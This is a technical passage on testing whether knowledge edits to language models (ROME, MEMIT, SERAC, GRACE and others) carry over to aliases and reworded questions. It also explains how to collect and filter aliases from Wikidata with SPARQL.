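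They trained the adapter on half of each subject's generated names, shuffled names and added contexts, and kept the other half for testing. This separation matters because an adapter could simply learn the names in its training set. On CounterFact, the percentages changed as follows:

| Model and editor | Names seen in training | Unseen names | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
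| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 73.3 → 89.9 | 73.4 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, ROME | 63.2 → 81.0 | 62.7 → 75.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | 75.9 → 95.7 | 74.8 → 89.7 | 90.3 → 81.8 |

REP's results are better evidence for the role of keys than the similarity measurements are, because REP changes the keys and leaves the edited value alone. On Llama-2, it removed about a third of ROME's failures on unseen names and more than two thirds of those on seen names. The remaining failures could come from keys that the adapter didn't move far enough, from later layers, or from bad names.

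The loss in locality is small on Llama-2 but larger on Qwen2, where locality fell from 92.5% to 76.4% with EMMET, a relative of ROME and MEMIT. An adapter that matches more names for a subject can also wrongly match other subjects.

Even without an adapter, two different subjects can have similar keys. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys were close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", and the closest match for the BMW Z3 ended in "The Toyota Celica". Editing a fact about Jordan could therefore affect what the model recalls about Kobe Bryant.

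It's hard to judge how serious this is from the published scores. The score for Jordan and Kobe is 3,898.8, but this is the raw product $k_s^\top C^{-1} k_*$. Without the same product for Jordan's key with itself, we can't tell what fraction of the edit would reach the passage about Kobe. The search was also designed to find the worst matches in a very large text. In the ordinary locality test, ROME left 96% of related facts intact on Llama-2.

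These two faults limit how much an editor can gain by making the correction larger. If the correction in the logit example were 16 instead of 8, the edit would succeed for the alias at 0.20, with a final lead of 1.2 logits. But it would also change the answer for an unrelated subject at 0.20 with the same initial lead, and that answer should stay the same.

### How other editors fail

Fine-tuning also spreads a change to similar keys, but without the whitening. If a single gradient step on $W$ used only the name's last token, an alias would receive the fraction $k_s^\top k_* / k_*^\top k_*$ of the change. This is 98% in the two-component example, compared with zero for ROME. Real fine-tuning uses many steps and more than one token, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits Yao and colleagues' FT-L results, where the edited model gave the new answer for many aliases and for almost all neighbouring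 subjects.

An editor that stores edits in a separate memory fails on an alias when it doesn't match the question to the stored edit. In SERAC, a scope classifier does this matching.

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, found that SERAC's results depended mostly on this classifier. When they edited Llama-2-7B with facts from CounterFact, SERAC succeeded on all the edit questions and 98% of paraphrases, but on only 1.4% of questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences.

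They also tested pronouns, which are a more extreme change than an alias. They replaced the subject's name in the question with a pronoun, and before the question they put a Wikipedia passage about the subject with the old answer removed. The edited model had to work out from the passage who or what the pronoun referred to.

| Editor | New answer, original name | New answer, pronoun | Old answer, pronoun |
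|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.7 | 21.3 | 34.9 |
| MEMIT | 81.2 | 39.6 | 27.3 |
| SERAC | 70.9 | 5.3 | 43.4 |
| IKE | 93.2 | 83.5 | 8.7 |

SERAC lost the most, possibly because its classifier rarely matched a question about "he" or "it" to the stored edit. IKE lost the least, perhaps because the model had both the new fact and the passage in its prompt.

SERAC's classifier can do better with suitable training. *UniEdit* includes several kinds of harder question, one of which uses aliases. Across these harder questions, SERAC scored 81% with GPT-J, compared with 45% for ROME. Its score on them fell substantially when it was trained on one subject area at a time. A classifier trained only on paraphrases that keep the original name is unlikely to match "ping pang" to an edit about table tennis, so anyone reporting SERAC's alias accuracy should also say what it was trained on.

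GRACE has a much stricter matching rule. It stores an internal representation of each edit question and applies the edit only when a new question's representation is within a set distance of the stored one. In *UniEdit*, GRACE with GPT-J scored nearly 100% on the edit questions but 33.2% on the harder questions, about the same as the unedited model's 33.0%.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a reasoning model and questions from zsRE. GRACE scored 31% on the edit questions and 3% on paraphrases, the same as the unedited model's score on paraphrases. Neither paper gives a separate figure for GRACE on aliases. But if GRACE rarely applies an edit to paraphrases that keep the original name, it's unlikely to do well when the name changes too.

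Ren and colleagues also tested SCR, which stores edits as text and retrieves the relevant ones for each prompt. It scored 85% on the edit questions and 84% on paraphrases. Such a system can still fail on an alias if its search doesn't find the right entry. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026) measured a similar problem in a system that matches place names to records. The system ranked the right place first only 18% of the time when given aliases that the records didn't list. Adding the aliases to the records raised this to 64% but made searches that used the usual names somewhat less accurate. The result suggests that a text memory should store a subject's known aliases with each edit, although the system tested doesn't edit models. A test of such a memory should then include some unlisted aliases.

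An in-context editor always puts the new fact in the prompt, so the difficulty is connecting the two names. ICE's perfect alias scores in RippleEdits fit this explanation, because Cohen and colleagues had removed questions that the unedited model couldn't answer. A tester can check the cause of a failure by stating in the prompt that the two names refer to the same thing. If the model then gives the new answer, it probably failed before because it hadn't connected the names.

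### Popular subjects

A popular subject may be harder to edit because the old answer starts with a larger lead. Suppose the old answer leads by 4 logits instead of 2, and ROME makes a larger correction of 10 logits so that the new answer still ends up 6 logits ahead under the original name. The break-even fraction then rises from 0.25 to 0.40, and the alias at 0.35, which succeeded before, now fails by half a logit.

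Ma and colleagues found some support for this with paraphrases. They measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, its number of links in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths between it and the object in Wikidata. When they used ROME and MEMIT on CounterFact, success on the edit question fell slightly as popularity rose, while success on paraphrases fell much more. For subjects with the most page views, paraphrase success was about 14 points below average with ROME and 11 with MEMIT. For subjects with the most Wikidata links, it was 21 points below average with ROME and 13 with MEMIT.

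These paraphrases kept the original name, so the result may not carry over to aliases. In RippleEdits, ROME's alias accuracy on GPT-J was higher for popular subjects than for randomly chosen ones. Perhaps a model trained on a lot of text about a subject also gives its names more similar keys, which would offset its stronger tendency to give the old answer. However, Cohen and colleagues found that edits to popular subjects caused more errors on questions about logical consequences. These results don't establish whether popularity raises or lowers accuracy on aliases.

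Popularity is also a poor substitute for testing whether the model can recall the original fact. Ma and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between the two for most relations. Another reason to record popularity is that it differs between datasets. They found that many CounterFact entities had between 100 and 1,000 monthly page views, while entities in common question-answering datasets more often had between 10,000 and 100,000. Good results on CounterFact may therefore overstate how well edits hold for the subjects people usually ask about.

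### Comparing "Republic of Slovenia" with "Prince Roger Nelson"

Both of these aliases add two words to the original name, but one puts them before the name and the other puts them after it. This matters because these models process text from left to right, so the key at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

In "Republic of Slovenia", the model reads two extra words before reaching the last token of "Slovenia". ROME averaged its key over random texts that ended in "Slovenia", so the extra words might act like the random words that came before the name in those texts. If they do, much of the edit should carry over to the alias.

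In "Prince Roger Nelson", the last token belongs to "Nelson", which ROME didn't use to compute its key, but the edited matrix processes every token in the prompt. In "The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is", the model computes the key at "Prince" without using the words after it, so the key is exactly the same as in "The sibling of Prince is" and the correction has its full effect there. The result then depends on whether later layers use the information at "Prince" or at "Nelson". The last token of a name usually matters most, but Meng and colleagues found exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows Media Player", where the first word mattered most.

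Asking the edited model who Prince Harry's sibling is makes a good control, because "Prince Harry" also begins with "Prince" and the edit has its full effect at that token. In the RippleEdits example, the musician's new sibling is Nicholas Carminowe. If the edited model also gives Carminowe as Prince Harry's sibling, its correct answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" is weak evidence that it has connected that name with "Prince".

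The evidence on whether a shared ending helps is indirect. In tests by Yan and colleagues on Llama-2, ROME succeeded 90% of the time when unrelated text came before an intact name, but only 13% when they shuffled the name's tokens. Sharing the same tokens is therefore not enough, but an edit can still work when the text before an intact name changes a lot. This suggests that an edit should often work for an alias that ends with the original name.

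However, Yan and colleagues use "Republic of Slovenia" as an example of a name on which edits fail. The model may process "Republic of" differently from unrelated text because it is part of the country's name. Yan and colleagues also plotted the keys of several names for Slovenia and found that some were close to the original and others far away. They don't report separate success rates for aliases that share an ending with the original name, which would directly test whether a shared ending matters.

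Such a test should compare the model's tokens as well as the words. Llama-2 splits "Slovenia" into "Sloven" and "ia", and "ia" could also end the name of another country. A shared last token may therefore mean very little unless the tokens before it match too. Word overlap has a different weakness, which these examples show:

| Original name | Alias | Shared words, out of all distinct words | Position of the original name | Same last word |
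|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Republic of Slovenia | 1 of 3 | End | Yes |
| Prince | Prince Roger Nelson | 1 of 3 | Start | No |
| PRDM16 | PR domain containing 16 | 0 of 5 | Absent | No |
| table tennis | ping pang | 0 of 4 | Absent | No |

The first two aliases have the same word overlap, but ROME's mechanism gives different reasons to expect each to work. The gene's names share no whole words, but they could share a last token if the model splits "PRDM16" before "16".

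For each alias, a test should therefore record how many words it shares with the original name, where the original name appears in it, if at all, and whether the two names end in the same token for the model under test. It should also record the subject's popularity, for example as monthly page views. Comparing aliases of the same subject is clearest because popularity and the edited fact stay constant. For Slovenia, one could compare "Republic of Slovenia" with "Slovenija", the country's name in Slovene, if the unedited model places both in Europe.

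## Changing the wording and the name separately

When an edited model fails to complete "ping pang, that originated in", the cause could be the name or the wording, because Yao and colleagues changed both. A tester can separate the two by asking four questions about each edit. These combine two wordings (the one in the edit and a new one) with two names (the original and an alias). For the Slovenia edit, the questions are:

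| | Original name | Alias |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Which continent is Slovenia in? | Which continent is the Republic of Slovenia in? |
| New wording | Slovenia belongs to what continent? | The Republic of Slovenia belongs to what continent? |

If the edit holds, the answer to all four is "Antarctica".

### Reading the four scores

Suppose a tester asks four such questions about each of 100 edits, and the edited models give the new answer this often:

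| | Original name | Alias | Loss from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 98% | 60% | 38 points |
| New wording | 90% | 35% | 55 points |
| Loss from the wording | 8 points | 25 points | |

Changing only the wording costs 8 points, and changing only the name costs 38. If these losses simply added up, the score with both changes would be 98 − 8 − 38 = 52%. The actual score is 35%, so there is a further loss of 17 points when both change. In general, if $a_{wn}$ is the score with wording $w$ and name $n$, where 0 means original and 1 means changed, then

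$$\text{further loss} = a_{10} + a_{01} - a_{00} - a_{11} = 90 + 60 - 98 - 35 = 17$$

The 35% score on the last question, which changes both the wording and the name, doesn't show by itself that the name was the main problem. A different editor could get the same score on that question, but 98% on the edit question, 45% with new wording and 88% with an alias. That editor loses 53 points from wording and only 10 from names, so its developers should work on paraphrases.

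The further loss can occur even if a new wording affects both names equally. In the earlier logit example, the new answer led by 6 logits under the original name and by 0.8 under the first alias. Suppose a new wording reduces the lead by 1 logit under either name. The original name still passes, with a lead of 5, but the alias now fails by 0.2 because its lead was already small.

The figure of 17 also depends on assuming that losses add. If wording and name caused failures independently, the expected score with both changes would be 98 × (90/98) × (60/98), or about 55%, and the further loss would be 20 points. Adding losses also fails when they are large. If two changes each lowered the score by 60 points, the predicted score with both would be below zero. It's best to publish all four scores so that readers can make either calculation.

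Regardless of this choice, at least 15% of the edits pass with each change alone but fail when the changes are combined. Since 90% pass with new wording and 60% pass with an alias, at least 50% must pass both of those questions, but only 35% pass with the combined changes. This reasoning requires the same edits in all four cells, a condition that the RippleEdits scores Park and Jo report don't meet.

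### Published scores for three of the four cells

The results from Yan and colleagues in the previous section cover three of these cells, since they tested paraphrases and generated names but not the two together. Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, also report three, for edits to moral judgments. One of their edits changes "cheating demonstrates dishonesty" to "cheating demonstrates resourcefulness". The action, "cheating", takes the place of the subject, and the verb takes the place of the relation. They used GPT-4 to write ten rewordings of the action and ten of the verb for each edit, and tested 1,200 edits on GPT-2 XL. These are the average percentages:

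| Editor | Edit question | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 63 | 18 | 16 |
| LoRA | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| ROME | 100 | 79 | 27 |
| SERAC | 100 | 73 | 75 |
| IKE | 100 | 57 | 81 |

(LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone.)

ROME lost 73 points when the action changed and 21 when the verb changed. IKE lost 19 and 43 points, respectively. Averaging the two kinds of rewording would have given ROME 53% and IKE 69%, which would have hidden the editors' opposite weaknesses. Ripa and Davies attribute ROME's result to its use of the action phrase to compute the edit. This explanation fits the account of keys in the previous section.

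Rewording an action can change what it refers to, though, because an action isn't a named entity. One rewording of "cheating" is "bending the rules during an exam", which is arguably milder and could reasonably get a different answer. Some of ROME's 73-point loss may therefore come from the test questions.

### Writing the new wording

There are several ways to produce a paraphrase, and each can introduce errors that look like failures of the edit.

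De Cao and colleagues generated paraphrases by back-translation, using machine translation to turn each question into German and back. They produced 25 candidates for each question and discarded those that the unedited model answered differently from the original. Yao and colleagues object that back-translation often makes only minor changes. "On which continent is Slovenia?" is a valid paraphrase of the edit question, but a correct answer to it is very weak evidence that the edit holds for other wordings, and a test full of such questions will make the loss from rewording look small.

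Back-translation can also damage a question. De Cao and colleagues tested nine variants of editing methods on question answering, and all nine scored higher on human paraphrases than on back-translated ones. The main version of their own editor scored 92% and 87%. They suspect that some of the back-translated paraphrases were not fluent or didn't mean the same thing as the original. The rephrased Panzer 58 question in zsRE has both problems. It begins awkwardly, with "What year was the date for the launch", and "launch" could mean the tank's first public showing, years before an army commissions it.

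Templates written by people are usually more reliable. CounterFact takes its templates from ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates for 38 relations that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They started with existing templates, threw out incorrect automatic paraphrases, and added sentence patterns from Wikipedia and some of their own. Two more experts then reviewed the collection and removed any template they couldn't agree on.

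Even so, they aimed for what linguists call quasi-paraphrases, which have roughly the same meaning but aren't strictly equivalent, so the relation can change slightly with the wording. For example, *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) gives "was born in" and "is originally from" as two templates for one relation, though many people wouldn't say they are from the place where they were born. An edited model can also produce text in which the two differ. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to make Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents were from Frankfurt but that he was born and raised in Hanover. Whether that is a failure depends on which relation the edit was supposed to change.

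A template can also be too vague to show what its answer means. In one CounterFact edit, the new fact is that Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", meaning pastoral music, but the prompt doesn't mention music. Several edited models wrote about landscapes instead.

A program that inserts names into templates can make grammatical errors. "Which continent is {} in?" works for "Slovenia" but needs a "the" before "Republic of Slovenia". If the program leaves it out, the alias question has both a new name and a grammatical error, and the tester will attribute the combined effect to the name. The simplest solution is to store each alias with any article it needs.

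In other languages, the errors can be more serious. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) examines questions made by inserting translated names into translated templates. The Russian template for "was born" has a masculine verb, which is wrong for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. The paper compares these questions with machine translations of whole sentences, using an unedited Llama-2-7B. Whole-sentence translation raised accuracy from 58% to 67% in Czech and from 51% to 59% in Russian, but made almost no difference in Croatian. It may also have improved word choice, so grammar may not explain the whole gain. Still, the gains in Czech and Russian are about as large as the 8-point loss from wording in the hypothetical test.

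### Unrelated text in CounterFact's paraphrases

Many CounterFact paraphrases begin with a sentence unrelated to the subject. *CollabEdit* (2024) prints a record that changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. One of its paraphrase prompts is "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native". The other begins with a sentence about an unreleased album and ends "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". *STEAM* (2025) has a record about Skype whose paraphrase prompt opens with someone moving to Edmonton at age seven.

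*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) describes one version of the dataset in which the paraphrases reword the prompt and also put unrelated text in front of it. A failure could therefore come from either change. Yan and colleagues found that unrelated text could reduce ROME's success even when the name and question stayed the same.

The Darrieux prompts also allow a model to give a different answer without contradicting the edit. It could continue "a native" with "of Bordeaux". It could also answer "French" to the other prompt, because a person can speak a language that isn't her mother tongue.

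Anyone using CounterFact in the four-question design should either remove the opening sentences or put the same sentence in front of all four questions. To measure the effect of context as well, a tester could run all four questions twice, once with the sentence and once without.

### Rewriting with a language model and checking the result

A language model can produce more varied rewordings than back-translation, with less work than writing templates by hand, but it may change several things at once. If prompted only for a paraphrase, it may replace "Slovenia" with "this Alpine country" or add a detail that makes the question easier. The prompt should therefore include an instruction to keep the subject's name exactly as it is, and a program should confirm that the name still appears. It's also safer to have the model reword a template with a gap for the name, then fill that gap with each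 name in turn. If the model rewords the alias question separately, the two questions in the bottom row of the grid may differ in more than the name.

Checking the name doesn't show that the relation kept its meaning. To test that, Elazar and colleagues filled pairs of templates with the same subject and object and asked graduate students whether the two sentences were paraphrases. They mixed in control pairs from different relations, which also shared a subject and object, so the students had to judge the templates themselves. The students' answers matched the expected ones for 95.5% of 156 candidate paraphrases and 98.3% of 61 controls. These figures are somewhat inflated because the students got a second chance at any answer that didn't match.

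Controls that use a different relation are often easy to spot. A harder control would use a closely related one, such as "was raised in" for "was born in". If a reviewer accepts that pair as paraphrases, their approval of the real paraphrases is weak evidence that they preserve the meaning.

Another check is to look for a person or place for which one sentence is true and the other false. A person born in Paris and raised in Lyon shows that "was born in" and "grew up in" are different relations. It's difficult to think of a country that is in a continent but doesn't belong to it, so the two Slovenia wordings pass.

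Relations with only one correct answer also make the test easier to interpret. Elazar and colleagues give the example of countries that border Greece. A model that answers "Albania" to one wording and "Bulgaria" to another is inconsistent, but both answers are correct. Elazar and colleagues measured consistency only on relations with a single answer, and *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) kept this restriction.

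Finally, the tester should ask the unedited model all four questions. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large, a language model from 2018, gave the same answer to both wordings in only 61% of pairs, even though it had to choose from a restricted list. Newer models are probably more consistent, but some of the apparent loss from rewording may predate the edit.

### Types of alternative name

The 60% score for aliases in the hypothetical test could be an average of very different results. If half of the names were full forms with a score of 85% and half were nicknames with a score of 35%, the average would be 60%. A tester should therefore label each alias by type:

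| Type | Original name | Alias | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full form | Slovenia | Republic of Slovenia | The article, and sometimes the period |
| Abbreviation | New York City | NYC | The letters may stand for something else |
| Former name | New York City | New Amsterdam | The period |
| Nickname | New York City | the Big Apple | The model may read it literally |
| Translation | Slovenia | Slovenija | The language of the answer |
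| Spelling variant | ping-pong | ping pong | Usually only the tokens |

The type of name change depends on which name the edit used. Yao and colleagues edited a fact about PRDM16 and tested "PR domain containing 16", a change from an abbreviation to a longer form. Editing under the longer form and testing the abbreviation might give a different result.

Some names belong to two types. "Ping pang" is a romanized translation, but a reader could also take it for a misspelling of "ping-pong". It's best to give such a name both labels or leave it out when comparing types.

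Spelling variants are useful because they hardly change the meaning. A model has probably linked "ping-pong" with "ping pong", so a missing link is unlikely to explain why an edit works on the first and fails on the second. Failures on translations are harder to interpret. When a model fails on "Slovenija", it may not have linked the Slovene name with the English one, or it may have switched to Slovene and given the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize.

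### Why a description isn't an alias

"The founder of Paisley Park Records" describes the musician Prince but isn't one of his names. Cohen and colleagues put questions that use such descriptions in a category called Compositionality II, separate from aliases. After an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model must name the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. To do this, it has to identify the founder as Prince and then retrieve the edited fact.

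A description such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" depends on a fact about the world, which could have been different or which another edit could change. If someone else had founded the company, the description would refer to that person, while "Prince Roger Nelson" would still refer to Prince. This difference remains even if an alias also counts as an extra fact, as in *PropMEND* (2025), which combines the edit with the founding of the company in one case and with the alias in the other. By the same test, "the Big Apple" is a nickname rather than a description, because it refers to New York even though New York isn't an apple.

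The scores also differ greatly. In the Popular subset of RippleEdits, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL got 100% on aliases and 21.2% on descriptions. Even GPT-3 with the new fact in its prompt got only 65.6% on descriptions, compared with 100% on aliases. The two editors that scored 100% on aliases in *SUIT* scored 0% on descriptions. A test with equal numbers of each would have given both editors 50%, which describes neither result. (The third method in that comparison also scored exactly 0% on descriptions, so the questions or the scoring may have been unusually strict.)

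The tester should therefore score descriptions separately, and do the same for UniEdit questions that combine an alias with other changes. In both cases, the tester should confirm that the unedited model knows the linking fact, such as who founded the company.

Separate scores are still subject to leakage. *PropMEND* reports that a correct answer already appears in the text of the new fact 100% of the time for both aliases and descriptions. An edited model that names the new sibling whenever someone asks about siblings would pass both tests.

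### When a new name changes the question

Replacing a name with an alias usually doesn't change the correct answer, but there are exceptions that a program that fills in templates won't detect.

Some questions are about the name itself, so substituting an alias can give away the answer or change it. With the alias substituted, "What does PRDM16 stand for?" becomes "What does PR domain containing 16 stand for?", which contains its own answer. Asking for the birth name of Prince Roger Nelson gives most of it away. The correct answer to whom a city was named after differs between its present and former names. The safest approach is to exclude relations such as official name, birth name, nickname and "named after" from alias tests.

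Other questions depend on the period. Suppose an edit changes Slovenia's currency from the euro to the yen, and the test asks for the currency of the Socialist Republic of Slovenia, the country's name when it was part of Yugoslavia and used the dinar. A model that answers "the dinar" is right, but its answer isn't evidence about the edit. The continent question doesn't have this problem, because Slovenia was in Europe under both names. A former name is suitable only if the pre-edit answer was correct the whole time people used that name. Questions about founding dates and heads of government need particular care.

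An alias can also contain the old answer. When Ripa and Davies changed the judgment on cheating from "dishonesty" to "resourcefulness", one of their rewordings of the action was "committing academic dishonesty". Having the old answer in the question makes the model more likely to repeat it. If the alias contains the new answer, the model may pass the test by copying it, even if the edit had no effect on that name.

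A program can catch these cases by searching each alias for every known name of the old and new answers, but it will miss hints that don't contain those names. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL seemed to infer where Madame de Montesson died mainly from the title "Madame", which suggests France. If an edit moved the origin of table tennis from England to China, "ping pang" would give a similar hint because it looks Chinese. A model could then answer "China" without connecting the name to table tennis.

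To look for such hints, the tester can compare each alias with a made-up name of the same kind. If the unedited model says that an invented "Madame de Valbrune" died in France, the title is probably enough to produce that answer. The tester should drop aliases that hint strongly at either answer, along with those that contain one. It's better to choose these before running the editor, because a tester who has seen the results may be tempted to remove only the aliases on which the edit failed.

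## Taking aliases from Wikidata

Wikidata is the most convenient source of aliases. It's free, it covers more than 100 million things, and it has supplied names for alias questions in zsRE, CounterFact and RippleEdits. But its editors add aliases to help people find pages, so the list for a subject can leave out a common name and include a string that nobody would put in a sentence. A tester has to sort through the list before writing questions.

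Each thing in Wikidata has a page called an item, with a unique identifier made up of Q and a number, such as Q2 for Earth. The top of the page shows a label, a short description and any aliases, which editors enter separately for each language. The label is the most common name for the item, according to Wikidata's help pages. Facts appear further down as statements, and each relation has its own identifier, such as P19 for place of birth.

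### What the alias field is for

Wikidata's *Glossary* explains that aliases help people find an item when they search for something other than its label. Its example is Earth, whose aliases include "Tellus" and "Blue Planet". Both are sensible search terms, but neither is ideal in a test question, because "Tellus" is a Latin name that English writers seldom use and "Blue Planet" could also mean a television series.

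*OpenTapioca* (Delpeuch, 2019) describes a program that finds mentions of Wikidata items in text, using only names from Wikidata. Delpeuch considered these names high in quality but narrow in their coverage of the names people use in ordinary text. Editors add an alias mainly so that the item is suggested when someone types that name, and the guidelines discourage adding common misspellings. When Delpeuch wrote, "Trump" was an alias of Donald Trump, but "Cameron" wasn't an alias of David Cameron.

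Wikidata also doesn't record how often people use each name, so a program can't tell from the list that "Tellus" is much rarer than "Earth". A listed alias is likely to be a real name for the subject, but it may hardly ever appear in the training data of the model under test.

### Matching the subject to an item

Suppose an edit changes the birthplace of Douglas Adams, who wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, from Cambridge to Oslo. To get his aliases, the tester first needs his Wikidata item. Wiki Education's *A Wikidata item*, a training page for new editors, points out that Wikidata has items for other people called Douglas Adams, including a British painter (Q21454969). If a program takes the painter's aliases instead, the edited model will probably fail on them, and the tester will blame the edit.

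The tester can find the right item by searching for one that has both the original name and the old answer. The new answer doesn't help, because a deliberately false fact won't be in Wikidata. A CounterFact record makes the search easy because it contains Wikidata identifiers for the relation and both answers, although it gives the subject only as text. With zsRE, the tester also has to identify the relation and the answer.

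This query, in Wikidata's query language SPARQL, finds the item and fetches its names:

```sparql
SELECT DISTINCT ?item ?kind ?name WHERE {
  VALUES ?given { "Douglas Adams"@en "Douglas Adams"@mul }
  ?item rdfs:label|skos:altLabel ?given ;
        wdt:P19 wd:Q350 .
  VALUES (?property ?kind) {
    (rdfs:label "label") (skos:altLabel "alias")
  }
  ?item ?property ?name .
  FILTER(LANG(?name) IN ("en", "mul"))
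}
```

The first three lines inside the braces match any item with "Douglas Adams" as a label or alias and Cambridge (Q350) as its place of birth. The rest collects that item's labels and aliases. The writer's item is Q42, and its English aliases have included "Douglas Noel Adams", "Douglas Noël Adams" and "Douglas N. Adams".

A search like this can fail even when the item exists. Wikidata might give a hospital or a district as the birthplace while the dataset gives the city. Replacing `wdt:P19` with `wdt:P19/wdt:P131*` fixes many of these cases, because P131 links a place to the larger area that contains it. Wikidata may also have changed since the dataset's creators copied the fact. If the search returns nothing, or returns two people with the same name and birthplace, a second fact such as occupation may help. If it doesn't, it's safer to leave that edit out of the alias test, since a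 single wrong match can add several bad names.

Anyone who starts from Wikidata, as Cohen and colleagues did for RippleEdits, has the item's identifier already and can skip this step.

### Choosing languages

The query retrieves names marked `en`, for English, and `mul`, a newer code for names that are the same in many languages. According to the Wikimedia Phabricator task *Add termbox language code mul to reduce redundancy in Wikidata Labels*, editors were copying identical labels into hundreds of languages, which created a huge number of edits and a lot of repeated data. With `mul`, they can enter such a name once. Another Phabricator task changed the wording that editors see to "default values for all languages".

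An item can now have an English name without any text in its English field. The plan on Wikimedia Phabricator was for the software to try the reader's language and its usual substitutes first, then `mul`, and then English, so someone reading the page in English would see the `mul` name where the English one was missing. A SPARQL query that fetches names directly has no such fallback. `"Douglas Adams"@en` and `"Douglas Adams"@mul` are different values, and a filter for English alone discards the second.

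An English-only query can fail to find an item whose original name has moved to `mul`, or it can find the item but miss some of its aliases. Neither problem produces an error message, so the subject will seem to have few aliases or none. Scripts written before `mul` existed are especially likely to have these problems. While planning `mul`, developers asked on Wikimedia Phabricator whether people could still find an item with no label in their language.

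Including `mul` brings in some names that aren't English, because a name can be the same in many languages and still be unfamiliar to English readers. The `en` field also contains some non-English names, such as "Tellus". To find such names, a program can compare each alias with the item's labels in other languages. "Slovenija" differs from Slovenia's English label and matches its Slovene one, so the program can mark it as a translation. The tester can then score it separately or drop it.

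British English has its own code, `en-gb`, which is worth adding if spelling matters.

Labels in other languages can also be awkward in a sentence. Semenov and Sennrich point out that Russian labels for people put the surname first, as in "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", which reads like an official form. A tester working in Russian would have to reorder these names before using them.

### Removing duplicates and near-copies

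The same name may appear under both `en` and `mul`, and the query will return it twice because the language codes differ. To find duplicates, a program can convert every name to lowercase, remove accents and replace punctuation with spaces. It should use these converted names only for comparison and keep the original spelling for the questions. For New York, Semenov and Sennrich list the alias "The big Apple", which this method would match with "the Big Apple".

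For Adams, this turns "Douglas Noel Adams" and "Douglas Noël Adams" into the same string, so one can be removed. "Douglas N. Adams" remains a separate name.

Near-copies need a measure of similarity. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* uses one to make sure that almost identical place names don't end up in both the training and the test data. It breaks each name into all its runs of three, four and five characters, including markers for the beginning and end. If $G(a)$ is the set of runs in name $a$, then

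$$J(a,b) = \frac{|G(a) \cap G(b)|}{|G(a) \cup G(b)|}$$

and two names count as near-copies if $J$ is at least 0.8. With one marker at each end, "douglas noel adams" has 51 runs and "douglas n adams" has 42, of which 33 are the same. This gives $J = 33/60$, or 0.55, so both names stay.

The tester should also compare each alias with the original name. An alias that only adds a hyphen mostly tests spelling, so the tester should score it separately. Otherwise, five spellings of one name would look like five different names.

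### Rejecting names that belong to something else

A correct alias can still be unusable because it also names something else. Delpeuch's example is "USA", which can refer to the United States of America or the United States Army. Wikidata also allows two items to have the same label, such as "Curry", which is the label of both a programming language and a village in Alaska.

The tester can find shared names by running the earlier search again with each alias in place of "Douglas Adams" and without the birthplace. The alias "Douglas N. Adams" passes if its search returns only Q42. The search must again include both `en` and `mul`. Because it distinguishes capitals and accents, a thorough check would compare the simplified names from the previous step instead, and that requires a downloaded copy of the data.

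Two studies from 2026 measured how often names are shared, though neither gives a rate for aliases across all of Wikidata. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests whether an AI agent's memory returns the current version of a fact that has changed. Murshed shortened the names of people and organizations by rule, for instance turning "Marcelo Ebrard" into "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". Of the 1,122 short forms, only 3.5% belonged to more than one subject, but these affected 17% of the subjects, because each shared form belongs to at least two subjects and a subject can have several short forms.

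Murshed also collected 1,176 real alternative names from Wikidata aliases and Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from one title to another. None of them belonged to two of his test subjects. The place-name study found a rate of 3.4% in its main data but a much higher figure in GeoNames, a public database of places:

| Names | Where the study looked for a second match | Shared |
|---|---|---|
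| Short forms made by rule | Other subjects in StaleBench | 3.5% of names |
| Wikidata aliases and Wikipedia redirects | Other test subjects in StaleBench | 0% of names |
| Place aliases held out for testing | LinkedIn's list of places | 3.4% of names |
| Place aliases in GeoNames | Other places in GeoNames | 29.5% of name and place pairs |

The last figure counts pairs, so a name shared by ten places can count ten times. Still, the rate clearly depends on what else is in the list. Murshed's result of zero covers 467 subjects. A search of all of Wikidata, which has items for surnames, songs and paintings as well as people and places, would find many more matches.

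For this reason, rejecting every shared name would be too strict. It would remove "USA" as a name for the United States, and it would even remove "Douglas Adams" as a name for the writer, because of the painter. A better rule is to keep a shared name if the subject is far more prominent than anything else with that name. The place-name study uses a rule of this kind in training, to decide when the system may treat a place with the same name as a wrong answer. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure the prominence of the two places, the first must satisfy

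$$m_1 + 1 \ge \gamma\,(m_2 + 1)$$

for a fixed $\gamma$ greater than 1. An alias test could measure prominence by the number of Wikipedia editions with an article about each item, which Wikidata records. With $\gamma = 10$, a writer with articles in 100 editions would pass against a painter with an article in one, since 101 is more than 20. The choice of 10 is arbitrary, so the tester should fix it before running the editor and publish it with the results.

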